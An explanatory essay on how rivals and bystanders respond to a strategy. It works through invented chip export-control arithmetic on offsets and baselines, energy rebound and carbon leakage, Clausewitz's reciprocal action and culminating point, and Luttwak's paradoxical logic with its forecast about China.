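# How rivals and third parties respond to a strategy, and how plans can account for it

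## What does a plan miss when it leaves out how others will respond?

A strategy is a plan for reaching a goal when resources are limited and other people have goals of their own. Every strategy contains a causal story, the chain of causes and effects by which its actions are supposed to achieve its goal. For example, a government that restricts chip sales to a rival country may expect the rival to have less compute (the processing power needed to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models), its developers to build weaker models as a result, and its armed forces to gain less from them. Each step depends on what other people do. If the rival builds its own chips, or traders in a third country resell chips to it, the restrictions will reduce its compute by less than planned, and the later effects will be smaller too.

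British officials call the causal story a "theory of change", and HM Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, *The Green Book 2026*, requires them to state the assumptions behind it. Writers on military strategy often prefer "theory of success". In *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, Meiser (2024) says he defined strategy as a theory of success to shift strategists' attention from allocating resources to causing success.

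In the Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*, Colonel Steve Heffington, who teaches at the US National War College, defines a theory of success as a hypothesis that action X will produce reaction Y from the target, because of reason Z, and that the reaction will move conditions toward the goal. In his example, a US carrier group sails through the Taiwan Strait after Chinese military aircraft have entered Taiwan's air defence zone. The voyage itself protects nobody, so it works only if Beijing takes it as proof that the United States would defend Taiwan and therefore finds later American threats more believable. Beijing might instead see an empty display, or even attack the ships. Once the strategist has written down the expected reaction, others can check it, for instance against what China did after earlier voyages.

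Many definitions of strategy leave out the opponent's reaction. In *Western strategy's two logics*, Milevski (2023) distinguishes an instrumental logic, in which means serve ends, from an adversarial logic, in which somebody is trying to stop you. He finds only the instrumental logic in well-known definitions by the strategists Colin Gray, Basil Liddell Hart and J. C. Wylie. Liddell Hart's definition is about applying military means to the ends of policy, and without the word "military" it would also fit a task with no opponent, such as building a dam. For the adversarial logic, Milevski turns to the economist Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to nuclear deterrence and described a strategic situation as one where each participant's best action depends on what he expects the others to do. Bernard Brodie, another nuclear strategist, had little use for the refinements of game theory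 but valued its constant reminder of "an opponent who will react to our moves".

An adversary has aims that conflict with the plan and may act to defeat it. A bystander, such as an ally, a neutral state or a firm in another country, is not the plan's target, but its response can still change the result, even if it intends no harm. For example, when a group of countries cuts its use of coal and oil, world fuel prices fall, and people elsewhere burn more because fuel is cheaper. One of the modelling studies in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the UN climate panel's review of the research, found that this price effect would be the main way in which rising emissions elsewhere offset cuts made under a Kyoto-style treaty.

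### The main kinds of response

People who face a new rule, weapon or price can respond in many ways, but most responses are versions of these nine:

- Match: an airline cuts its fares and a competitor on the same route cuts its own by as much.
- Accelerate: Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese AI developers "may need to speed up their pace" while US executives were calling for a slowdown, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026).
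- Substitute: Chinese developers short of advanced chips turned to models that need less compute, one of the adaptations described in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).
- Evade: a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).
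- Retaliate: a country whose steel faces a new tariff puts a tariff on the other side's soybeans.
- Lobby: a manufacturer asks the legislature to exempt its products from a new safety rule.
- Free-ride: a small ally trims its defence budget because a larger one has just raised its own.
- Cooperate: Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on chipmaking tools similar to the American ones of October 2022.
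- Do nothing: a steelmaker stays in a country that has begun to tax carbon, because moving would cost more than the tax.

One actor can respond in several of these ways at once. A company may publicly lobby against a rule while its engineers look for a way around it. Evasion and substitution reduce what the measure achieves, while successful lobbying removes the measure. Retaliation may leave the original effect intact but harm people the planner had not considered, such as soybean farmers. Free-riding arises when the plan produces a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. National security is the usual example, since an ally who will be protected anyway has less reason to pay for it.

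Cooperation from others helps a plan succeed, so a planner who ignores it will underestimate the plan's chances. The American chip controls would have been far less effective if Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had been free to sell the equipment that American firms could not.

### How much of the effect survives

An invented example shows how to quantify these responses. A country controls the export of AI chips to a rival. Without the control, the rival would have had 150 units of compute, 130 imported and 20 produced at home. The control blocks 100 of the imported units. The rival then raises its home production to 55 units and gets another 15 through third countries.

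| Units of compute | Without the control | With the control, if nobody responds | With the control, after responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imports | 130 | 30 | 30 |
| Home-made | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| Through third countries | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 100 |

The left-hand column of figures is the baseline: what the others would have done had the action not been taken. The direct effect is what the action would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour in response, here 150 − 50 = 100 units. The net effect is what it achieves after everyone has responded, compared with the baseline, here 150 − 100 = 50 units. The offset is the share of the direct effect that the responses cancel:

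offset = (direct effect − net effect) ÷ direct effect = (100 − 50) ÷ 100 = 50%

A planner who leaves out the responses expects the rival to end up with 50 units and is wrong by a factor of two. A critic can make the opposite error by counting all 55 home-made units and 15 smuggled ones as reactions to the control, which gives an offset of 70%. But the rival would have made 20 of the home-made units anyway, so only 35 of them are a response. Adding the 15 smuggled units gives the correct offset of 50%.

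The offset can be below 0% or above 100%. It is negative if the responses add to the measure's effect, as when an ally imposes a matching control and the rival loses more than the original 100 units. Above 100%, the rival ends up with more compute than it would have had without the measure.

Economists have been estimating ratios of this kind for decades, mostly for energy. If a car engine becomes 5% more efficient but fuel use falls by only 2%, because people drive more when driving is cheaper, the missing three-fifths of the expected saving is called the "rebound". *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) pools 1,118 estimates from 43 studies of households and puts the average rebound at about 41% to 52%. *The rebound effect in road transport*, which pools 76 studies, puts the direct rebound at around 12% in the short run and 32%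 in the long run, since people need years to change their cars and where they live. An evaluation done soon after a measure begins will therefore tend to overstate its long-run savings.

Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions outside the countries that adopt a climate policy, divided by the reduction inside them. Estimates depend heavily on the model. Two of the studies that the IPCC reviewed gave central figures of about 11%. A third, which let energy-intensive firms behave strategically and treated their products as interchangeable, gave a range of 25% to 130%. A rate above 100% means that the policy would raise world emissions. The IPCC also reported reasons to doubt such high figures, since transport costs favour local producers and governments tend to exempt the industries most likely to leave. More recent work with trade data also suggests lower rates. An OECD working paper, *How different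 climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and finds a median leakage rate of around 3%. The average is 14% because a minority of cases, such as basic metals and small open economies, have very high leakage.

None of these percentages carries over to a contest between states, because a rival may be trying to defeat an export control, while drivers are not trying to defeat the fuel-efficient engine. The energy research does show that responses usually cancel part of an effect and can reverse it completely only under special conditions. Anyone who claims that a measure is bound to backfire should identify those conditions.

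### The trouble with baselines

The example gave the baseline, but in practice nobody observes it. Analysts have to estimate it, and the answer depends on their estimate even when the rival ends up with the same 100 units. Suppose the rival's government had already been paying for new chip factories, so that home production would have reached 45 units without any control, with imports still at 130. The baseline is then 175, the net effect 75 and the offset 25%. If home producers had instead been losing customers to better foreign chips and would have made only 5 units, the baseline would be 135, the net effect 35 and the offset 65%.

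Last year's figure is the wrong baseline for judging the control. If the rival had 90 units the year before, its total has grown to 100 under the control, and the control appears to have done nothing. *The Green Book 2026* rules out this kind of mistake by using "business as usual" as the benchmark, which "does not mean doing nothing". Officials must work out how people and organisations would have pursued their own objectives without the new policy. Results that would have happened anyway are called deadweight, and the 20 home-made units are an example.

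The dispute over American chip controls is largely about what China would have done without them. Critics say the controls drove China to build its own industry. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counters that China had by 2015 set official targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment, well before the modern controls began in 2018. It also argues that research spending by Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls began. China also came to dominate solar cells, where there were no American controls to react to. An essay in American Affairs disagrees, arguing that without the controls, Chinese chip factories would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic tools, whatever the government wanted.

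These positions are closer than they look. A government can set targets for years while its factories keep buying better foreign machines, so the targets are weak evidence of what the factories would have bought without the controls. The growth figures are stronger evidence, but they cannot show how fast growth would otherwise have been. CSIS accepts that the controls increased China's desire for home-made equipment, but adds that desire is not the same as success. In the example, a rival may want 100 more home-made units and manage 35.

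Reactions can also begin before the action does. In 2019, the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC put hundreds of people to work on replacing American suppliers, because it feared controls were coming, although no significant ones applied to it yet. Other Chinese firms stockpiled foreign equipment. Both responses make a control look better in a before-and-after comparison than it was. Replacement work that started early looks like part of the baseline, so the reaction seems too small. Stockpiling raises imports before the control and lowers them afterward, while firms still have stock, so the control seems more effective than it was.

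### Why a visible reaction does not prove failure

In the example, the home-made share of the rival's compute rises from 13% (20 of 150) to 55% (55 of 100), while the total falls by a third. The share rises partly because the rival makes more and partly because it gets less from other sources. If home production had stayed at 20 and nobody had smuggled anything, the share would still have tripled, to 40%. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market will reach 50% in 2026. That figure doesn't show how much compute China has, or would have had without export controls.

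Reactions to export controls, such as a new factory or a smuggling ring put on trial, are also easier to see than the chips that never arrived. AI Frontiers reads large-scale smuggling as a sign that the controls were working, since Chinese firms turned to it because the country could not make enough advanced chips itself. That inference is reasonable as long as smuggling is costly and limited in volume. If smugglers could replace every blocked chip at little extra cost, the same trials would be evidence that the controls had failed. Only an estimate of the total number of chips smuggled could show which is the case.

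Total compute may be the wrong thing to count, because a rival can also respond at a later step, by getting more out of the compute it has. Suppose the shortage pushes the rival's engineers to get 10% more work from each unit. Its 100 units now do the work of 110, so the net effect shrinks to 40 and the offset is 60%, even though no more chips have crossed the border. Whether that is good enough depends on what the plan needed. If the goal was to keep the rival below 120 units' worth of work, the control has succeeded despite the rival's response. If the goal was to keep it below 80, the control has failed, and it would have failed even without the engineers' improvements.

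## What did Clausewitz mean by calling war an interaction?

The chip example stopped after the rival's first response. In a longer contest, the first country would then act against the new factories and the smugglers, the rival would respond to that, and so on. Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, put this back-and-forth at the centre of his theory in *On War*. His widow published the book in 1832, the year after he died. He called the process *Wechselwirkung*, which English translators render as "reciprocal action" or "interaction". He compared war to a wrestling match in which each man tries to throw the other.

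### Three pushes towards the extreme

Book One begins with war in the abstract, between two opponents with no past, no allies and no purpose except to beat each other. Three reciprocal actions then drive both towards the extreme.

The first concerns violence. A side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over one that holds back, so its opponent must become equally ruthless. The second concerns the aim. An enemy who can still fight may win and impose his own terms, so each side must try to leave the other defenceless. The third concerns effort. Each side must work hard enough to overcome the other's resistance, which Clausewitz describes as the product of the means available and the strength of will. Spies can count soldiers and guns but can only guess how strong the enemy's will is, so each side makes more effort than its estimate calls for, which gives the other a reason to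 do the same. Mathematical models of arms races later described a similar sequence.

### Why real wars stop short

Clausewitz did not expect real wars to follow this logic to the end. Real opponents know something about each other before the fighting starts, so each can judge the other by what he is and does instead of assuming the worst. A war also consists of more than one blow, so each side can correct mistakes in its preparation and does not have to commit everything at the start. A country cannot use all its troops, territory and allies at once, so both sides keep something back. A defeated state may also hope to recover its losses later through politics, which gives it less reason to fight to the last.

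Reciprocal action can also limit a war, because when one side makes less than its full effort, the other has a good reason to limit its own. So interaction doesn't by itself imply escalation, and anyone who predicts escalation needs to explain why one side's restraint would not lead to restraint by the other.

The advantage of defending helps explain why armies spend so much of a war doing nothing. If waiting helps one side, it should hurt the other, but the side it hurts may still be too weak to attack. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to win, and that an army of 150 faces an army of 100 that is expecting reinforcements. The larger army would rather fight today than next month, but it would need 200 to win by attacking. The smaller army is also too weak to attack, so both wait.

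Poor information adds to the delay. A commander knows his own position far better than the enemy's, and Clausewitz thought people were more likely to overestimate an opponent than to underestimate him. Ignorance can also lead to a rash attack, but on balance he expected it to slow the fighting. Overestimating an enemy can therefore make generals slower to move, even as it leads their government to arm more heavily.

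Finally, policy sets the aim. A government that wants a border province does not need to destroy the enemy state, and the less it demands, the less the enemy will usually sacrifice to refuse. But Clausewitz adds that the same demand can provoke different reactions from different peoples, or from one people at different times. He also notes that a trivial quarrel can set off an enormous response when tension is already high.

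### Acting on something that reacts

In Book Two of *On War*, Clausewitz argues that war is neither an art nor a science, because a general acts against "a living and reacting force". An engineer works on dead material, and a painter works on minds and feelings, which Clausewitz considers alive but yielding. He compares war to business competition, where people with conflicting interests also respond to one another, and thinks it is even more like politics between states.

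Clausewitz was arguing against theorists who wanted to give war fixed principles, such as his contemporaries Heinrich von Bülow and Antoine-Henri de Jomini. One such theory tried to predict an army's prospects from the angle between the army and its supply base. Clausewitz agreed that supply bases matter, but he objected that such theories covered only physical quantities and the actions of one side. An angle that threatens a stationary enemy may be useless, or dangerous, once that enemy moves.

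Clausewitz's example of a rule that outlived its usefulness is the Prussian defeat of 1806. Frederick the Great had won battles with the oblique order, in which an army strengthens one wing and uses it to attack the enemy's flank. Twenty years after his death, several Prussian generals used the same formation against Napoleon and ruined their army. Clausewitz blames them for copying a method after circumstances had changed. He doesn't say that the French had prepared for it, although opponents have a reason to prepare for a method that has worked. His remedy is a theory that trains a commander's judgment before battle and leaves decisions during the battle to the commander.

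### The culminating point

An attacker can bring about his own defeat by continuing a successful advance for too long. Clausewitz defines the culminating point of the attack as the point where an advancing army has just enough strength left to defend its gains and wait for peace.

The attacker starts out stronger, and at first victory adds to his advantage. The enemy loses men, depots and provinces, and his allies may abandon him. But advancing also weakens the attacker. He has to leave troops behind to besiege fortresses and guard a lengthening supply line, and replacements have farther to travel. Much of this would happen even against a sluggish enemy. Other losses come from how people respond. The defender fights harder because he is in greater danger, raiders attack the supply line, and neutral states join the war because they fear the winner. The winning side may also relax. Clausewitz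 thought the attacker's superiority usually shrinks as he advances. The attack succeeds if the enemy makes peace before the attacker passes the culminating point. After that, the counterblow is usually much more violent than the original attack.

Clausewitz considers defence the stronger form of war, but he argues that an exhausted attacker who stops to defend loses many of its advantages because he is on enemy territory. He can still use the ground, but he has no prepared positions or stores, the population is against him, and an enemy who has lost territory is less likely to stay passive. Attackers also find it hard to notice when to stop. They came to take territory, their spirits are high, and like a horse pulling a load uphill, they may find it easier to carry on than to halt.

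Clausewitz left Prussian service to fight Napoleon, and in *The Campaign of 1812 in Russia* he analysed the invasion he had seen from the Russian side. More than 500,000 men crossed the Russian border in June. The Russians retreated and Napoleon followed. When he halted near Vitebsk in early August, his central force was still more than twice the size of the Russian one. Hunger, disease, desertion and the need for garrisons kept reducing it. At Borodino in September, about 130,000 of his men met a Russian army of roughly equal size. Both sides lost heavily, the Russians withdrew again, and Napoleon entered a nearly empty Moscow.

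By then only a peace settlement could make the advance worthwhile. Tsar Alexander had come to terms after a defeat in 1807, and Napoleon waited in Moscow for about five weeks, hoping he would do so again, but Alexander refused to negotiate. The French began their retreat in October. When they reached the Berezina river in late November, they had about a fifth of their original strength, and Napoleon's allies were starting to desert him.

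Clausewitz thought that Napoleon could win only by breaking the Russian government's will, and that taking Moscow was the best way to attempt it. The attempt failed because the government stayed firm and the people stayed loyal. He therefore rejected the view that Napoleon simply went too far, passing the culminating point somewhere on the road, say at Smolensk. He did criticise Napoleon for wasting so much of his army on the way, and the two explanations are connected, since a smaller army in Moscow gave Alexander less reason to give in. On either account, Napoleon could not have worked out from a map where to stop, because that depended on what Alexander would do. The strategist Edward Luttwak later extended the culminating point from invasions to strategy in general.

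### War as a nonlinear system

Beyerchen (1992) argued in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* that modern mathematics provides a vocabulary for what Clausewitz had understood. A linear system meets two conditions. Its output is proportional to its input (f(au) = af(u)), so doubling the cause doubles the effect. Its effects also add up (f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v)), so an analyst can study the parts separately and sum the results. A nonlinear system breaks at least one of these conditions.

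Squaring is neither proportional nor additive. Doubling 3 to 6 quadruples the square, from 9 to 36. And (3 + 4)² is 49, while 3² + 4² is 25. The missing 24 is 2 × 3 × 4, which depends on both numbers. On Beyerchen's reading, war is similar because nobody can work out its course by studying each side's plan alone and adding the two together. He points out that wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight.

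He finds three sources of unpredictability in *On War*:

- **Interaction.** A military action sets off a series of responses and attempts to anticipate them. There are also loops within each side. Defeat lowers morale, so soldiers desert or abandon their weapons, and those losses lower morale further. A defeat that is twice as large can therefore do more than twice the damage.
- **Friction.** This is Clausewitz's term for the countless small difficulties that make simple things hard in war. They wear down an army's performance, and they garble orders on the way down and reports on the way up. Most of them come to little, but nobody can tell in advance which loose horseshoe nail will turn out to matter.
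- **Chance.** Here Beyerchen borrows three kinds from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. When a great many small causes combine, as in repeated throws of dice, statistics can cope. In other systems a cause too small to notice grows into a large effect. And some events look like accidents only because the analyst drew the boundary too narrowly. To a general who studies nothing but the battlefield, a change of government in the enemy's capital is bad luck.

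Clausewitz's own text covers the reacting opponent, friction, the constant role of chance and the disproportionate effects of defeat. Poincaré's classification came later, as did the comparisons with entropy and information theory and the mathematics of chaos, in which immeasurably small differences at the start produce entirely different outcomes. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity in a three-equation model of the weather in the early 1960s. Beyerchen says explicitly that Clausewitz did not anticipate chaos theory.

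Some of the evidence also depends on translation. Beyerchen emphasizes a passage in which theory must keep its balance among passion, chance and policy "like an object suspended between three magnets". He connects it with a laboratory demonstration in which a pendulum swings over three magnets and never traces the same path twice. But he notes that the German has "points of attraction", and he can only suggest that Clausewitz may have seen such a demonstration. The passage he quotes on interaction also differs between translations. In the 1976 translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, the nature of interaction is "bound to make it unpredictable". In J. J. Graham's older version, reciprocal action opposes "anything like a regular plan". This is a weaker claim, because a commander might be unable to follow a fixed plan and still make good guesses about the enemy's next move.

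Later writers disagree about how far to take the comparison. Friedman (2022), in *War Is the Storm*, goes further than Beyerchen and puts complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory. *The Problem of Stability*, in Military Strategy Magazine, accepts that the new sciences supported Clausewitz's ideas about friction and uncertainty, but calls talk of a scientific revolution exaggerated.

Beyerchen makes a good case about what Clausewitz believed, but a weaker one about war itself. Nonlinear systems can be predictable, as squaring a number is, and he has no measurements showing that wars are chaotic in the mathematical sense. The weather comparison also leaves out an enemy's ability to change his plans when he learns what his opponent expects, which a storm cannot do. Clausewitz himself compared war to a game of cards, where players calculate odds and also try to read each other.

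### What a planner can still predict

Much of war is routine. Staff officers can work out how much food and how many wagons an army needs, and how far a column can march in a day. Clausewitz expected a commander to be able to calculate a march exactly, and he accepted standard methods for the lower ranks, where small events are so numerous and similar that their differences even out. He compared that kind of work to mowing a field, and the great decisions of a war to felling large trees, each of which has to be handled individually. Beyerchen also accepts that some relationships in war are linear, though he considers them exceptions.

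The objection that Clausewitz's admirers exaggerate the uncertainty of war is partly right, since wars often depend on supply, and supply can be calculated. But the calculation assumes that the enemy won't attack the wagons. In 1758 Frederick the Great was besieging the Austrian-held fortress of Olmütz when the Austrians destroyed a large supply convoy at Domstadtl, and he had to give up the siege. On his retreat he used half his army to escort 4,000 wagons, which were an easy target, and they got through. According to Clausewitz, the Austrian commander Daun held back because he feared an attack by the other half. People tend to credit the escort in such cases, because the attack that the enemy feared never happened. An analyst who counted only the convoys that arrived would conclude that supply was safe and predictable, and would miss that the threat of attack had protected it.

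Supply calculations are still useful for setting limits. Napoleon's staff could have used them to estimate how long the army could stay in Moscow, whatever Alexander decided, but not to predict whether he would negotiate.

Clausewitz answered such questions with conditional rules of thumb. One was that a thousand men raiding an undefended province will usually draw off more than a thousand defenders, because the enemy does not know where the raiders will go next. The rule fails if the enemy ignores the raid and plunders a province in return. Larger diversions may also bring in local forces that would otherwise have stayed out of the war. He thought the British landings in Holland in 1799 and 1809 had increased France's total means of resistance. Another rule was that small allies tend to desert a great power that is losing, while other states tend to come to the rescue of a small state close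 to destruction. He expected a commander to adjust such rules to the character of the government and people he faced, but still called the result a guess.

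## Does success in strategy turn into its opposite, as Luttwak argued?

In *Strategy* (1987, revised 2001), Edward Luttwak applied Clausewitz's culminating point to everything opponents do to each other, from designing a torpedo to building up a great power. He argues that a "paradoxical logic" governs all dealings between people who are fighting or might fight. Most people accept the Roman advice to prepare for war if you want peace, but in the rest of life, where common sense works, nobody tells a person who wants to lose weight to eat more. Luttwak thinks conflict tends to reward behaviour that looks contradictory and defeat straightforward behaviour, and that a course of action tends to turn into its opposite if it goes on long enough.

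### Why a bad road can be the better one

Luttwak's simplest example is an advancing army that must choose between two roads. One is broad, direct and paved, and the other is narrow, winding and unpaved. Without an enemy, the army would take the first. But the enemy can also see which road is better and will probably defend it, so the army may do better on the bad road, because its poor condition makes it less likely to be defended.

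An army that takes the bad road hopes to surprise the enemy. Luttwak thinks surprise differs in kind from advantages such as greater numbers, because it stops the enemy from reacting, and the enemy's reactions are what make war difficult. While the surprise lasts, he writes, the conduct of war becomes "mere administration".

The measures that achieve surprise also weaken the force using them. A long detour tires soldiers, wears out vehicles and leaves stragglers behind, and secrecy hinders preparation. In April 1980, American forces tried to rescue diplomats held captive in Iran, and security was so strict that the army, air force and marine units never rehearsed together. Luttwak gives this as one reason why the raid collapsed at Desert One, its meeting point in the Iranian desert. Deception can also be expensive. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies built great quantities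 of dummy equipment to suggest that vast armies were waiting to cross the Channel. The effort was wasted, because German reconnaissance planes could no longer get through to see the dummies. German spies working for the Allies passed on the same false story at almost no cost.

An army that gives up some of its strength to surprise the enemy may still fail to achieve surprise. At Kursk in July 1943, Germany sent some 2,000 tanks to cut off a bulge in the Soviet front. Soviet intelligence had discovered the plan, and the tanks ran into minefields and layers of antitank guns, with Soviet armour waiting behind them. Complicated plans also break down more often than simple ones, even if the enemy does nothing. So Luttwak does not always recommend the least expected action. An army that used almost all its troops to mislead the enemy would achieve surprise but have too few left to win the battle.

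In Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 1987 edition, the business scholar Steven Postrel objected that the guessing need not go on forever. If the defender expects the attacker to choose the bad road, he will guard that one, which makes the good road attractive again. Game theorists have a way to end this regress. Suppose the attacker's chances of breaking through are as follows (the numbers are invented):

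| | Defender guards the good road | Defender guards the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the good road | 30% | 90% |
| Attacker takes the bad road | 70% | 10% |

Taking the bad road lowers the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points, whether or not the defender is on it. If the defender guards the good road two-thirds of the time, the attacker's chance is ⅔ × 30% + ⅓ × 90% = 50% on the good road and ⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 10% = 50% on the bad one. If the attacker picks his road by tossing a coin, the defender can't do better by guarding one road more often than the other. These odds are an equilibrium because neither general would gain by changing his own, even if he knew the other's.

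At the equilibrium, both roads give the attacker the same chance of success, because the enemy guards the bad road less. If he always took the bad road, he would soon meet a defender there and have a 10% chance. If the bad road instead lowered his chance of success by 65 points, he should never take it, because even undefended it would give him a 25% chance, less than the 30% he would have against the guards on the good road.

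### Weapons that work too well

Luttwak finds the same pattern in technology. The more damage a new weapon does, the harder the enemy works to defeat it, so its advantage is usually short-lived. *The Logic of War and Peace*, Hood's (2020) review of the revised edition, explains that modest equipment keeps its modest value for longer. In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers. *The Magnetic Mine* (Weapons and Warfare) reports that within sixteen days the Allies were towing a noisemaker called the Foxer, which set the torpedoes off too early. They could respond so fast because the Americans were developing their own acoustic torpedo and had already thought about countermeasures.

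In a passage quoted in Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, Luttwak concludes from such cases that prudence demands "diverse second-best equipment" as well as the best design. Engineers want to put all the money into the best design, but a single countermeasure can disable an entire force that has only one kind of weapon.

In a talk about his book *Strategy*, Luttwak (2002) gave an extreme example of this. If someone invented an antitank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat, the effect would be "no more tanks", and the weapon would have no targets left. But a country that bought the weapon because it feared tanks would have got what it wanted. Whether the purchase was a mistake depends on what the enemy builds instead of tanks and how dangerous that is.

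His largest example is nuclear weapons. In *Strategy: A New Era?*, a lecture at Yale, Luttwak (1989) described how they rose to a culminating point in the late 1950s and then declined. At the peak, the US Army planned to give units as small as a battalion nuclear weapons such as the Davy Crockett, a portable launcher with a range of 1.25 miles. The Soviet Union cut about 1.5 million men from its ground forces, many of them gunners, and replaced thousands of guns with a few hundred nuclear rockets and missiles. In Vietnam, American soldiers fought with rifles against rifles while their country's nuclear weapons went unused. By 1989 the American and Soviet armies were again preparing mainly for conventional war.

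Luttwak describes how nuclear weapons gained and then lost importance, but he does not show that the rise caused the fall. He considers it futile to rank the causes of the build-up, and warns against looking for causes in strategy at all. The fall is hard to explain as a gradual discovery that the weapons were too powerful. Luttwak points out that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build the first atomic bomb, had complained about their excessive power at the very start. Nuclear weapons also went on deterring nuclear attack, so they became less useful than the planners of the 1950s had hoped without becoming harmful to their owners.

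### Reaction and reversal are different claims

Luttwak makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that opponents react, so an action achieves less than it would against a passive enemy. The second is that if the action continues, their reactions will eventually make it self-defeating. In the chip example's terms, complete reversal requires an offset above 100%. The German torpedo example supports only the first claim.

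Another invented example shows what a reversal would require. A country adds x units of military strength, and its rivals together add x²/400 units in response.

| Units the country adds | Units its rivals add | Net gain | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 625 | −125 | 125% |

The culminating point is at 200 units. Beyond it, rivals add more than one unit in response to each unit the country adds, although the country remains better off than when it started until it reaches 400. A government that only compared its position with where it started would notice the problem far too late.

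Now suppose the rivals always add half as much as the country does. They still react to every step, but the country's net gain keeps growing and never reaches a culminating point. So reversal requires responses that grow faster than the action. In his 2002 talk, Luttwak expected such responses for much the same reason as Clausewitz: neutral countries turn against a winner, and its defeated enemies find new allies. But success sometimes shrinks the opposing coalition instead. Romania, a German ally, changed sides in 1944 as the Soviet army advanced.

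Luttwak thinks business is different. A hamburger chain with 2,730 outlets does not become weaker by opening another, because the law stops competitors from burning its outlets down. Postrel disagrees, since economists study many cases in which the obvious move backfires, including some in which a firm does better with higher costs. If Postrel is right, some of what Luttwak describes could also happen between companies that compete legally.

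Luttwak calls the logic "an objective phenomenon" that determines outcomes whether or not the people involved are aware of it. It works through ordinary causes. The enemy blocks the good road because it is good, neutral governments arm because they are afraid, and an army goes hungry because it has marched too far from its depots. Luttwak therefore looks for the logic in the results of what states do and pays less attention to what their leaders intended.

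Leaders who are aware of this reversal can still change the result. Luttwak advises them to stop before the culminating point, which would be useless advice if they had no choice. Elsewhere he describes states as "trapped by the paradoxes of the logic of strategy", quoted in a blogger's *Review of "The Rise of China vs. The Logic of Strategy"*. The two statements are consistent if he means that leaders cannot prevent others from reacting but can decide how far to provoke them.

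### The forecast about China

Luttwak made a testable forecast in *The Rise of China vs. The Logic of Strategy* (2012). He predicted that China's rapid economic and military growth would produce a coalition against it "quite independently of China's conduct" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). China's friends would become neutral, neutral countries would become adversaries, and the adversaries would join forces. He thought Japan, Australia, India, the Philippines, Vietnam, Indonesia and Mongolia had already begun to form an informal alignment centered on the United States. He also counted Russia among the countries resisting Chinese dominance. Because nuclear weapons made a great-power war unlikely, he expected the resistance to be mostly economic, through limits on trade, raw materials and technology. He predicted that this would slow or even partly reverse China's rise.

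Much of the coalition did form. The United States, Japan, Australia and India revived their joint security talks in 2017. Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Japan decided in 2022 to raise defence spending from about 1% of its national income to 2%, and in 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases. The American, Japanese and Dutch chip controls are the kind of economic resistance Luttwak had in mind.

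Other countries did not behave as Luttwak expected. Russia declared a "no limits" partnership with China in February 2022, and after it invaded Ukraine it sold China much of the oil that Europe had stopped buying. Indonesia joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in 2025. Vietnam upgraded its relations with Washington in 2023 and signed new agreements with Beijing three months later. Russia's alignment with China gives little support to Luttwak's forecast, even though he had warned that an American-led military alliance against China might push Russia to China's side. Russia broke with the West mainly over Ukraine, and his forecast allowed for Russia to end up on either side.

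The claim that a coalition would form against China has more support than the claim that China's growth alone would be enough to cause it. China's power grew throughout the period, but its neighbours' policies moved back and forth. The Philippines moved closer to China under President Duterte from 2016 and back towards the United States under his successor. India banned dozens of Chinese apps in 2020, after a border clash killed twenty of its soldiers, and relations improved once the two countries agreed on border patrols in 2024. China had also built military bases on disputed reefs and restricted Australian exports, so nobody can tell how large a coalition its growth would have produced without such provocations. Luttwak himself expected alarming behaviour to strengthen resistance.

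China's economic growth slowed from about 8% a year in 2012 to about 5% in 2024, as Luttwak had forecast, but a property slump and an ageing population explain much of the slowdown. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books had expected China to slow down within a decade or two even if nobody tried to contain it. China's armed forces also kept growing. The new alliances show that other countries reacted, but to show a reversal, Luttwak would need evidence that China ended up with less power or influence than if it had armed more slowly.

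### Echevarria's objections

The most detailed critique is *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?* by Echevarria (2010), a historian at the US Army War College. He argues that Luttwak's paradoxes disappear when stated carefully. "If you want peace, prepare for war" means "make yourself strong enough to deter an attack", which is ordinary reasoning with an ironic turn of phrase. A commander who takes the bad road accepts one risk to reduce another. Echevarria also explains the campaigns that Luttwak uses as evidence differently. For example, he argues that the Soviet army halted near Warsaw in the summer of 1944 because Stalin wanted the Germans to crush the Polish uprising in the city, rather than because the army was overextended.

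Echevarria mainly argues against what he calls the "preparation paradox", the belief that preparing for one kind of war makes another kind more likely. The Pentagon's 2008 *National Defense Strategy* made a version of this argument when it said that American dominance in conventional war had given adversaries a strong reason to adopt other methods. Echevarria replies that if enemies switched so easily, preparing for guerrilla war would lead them to return to conventional war, and the United States would have to change its forces endlessly.

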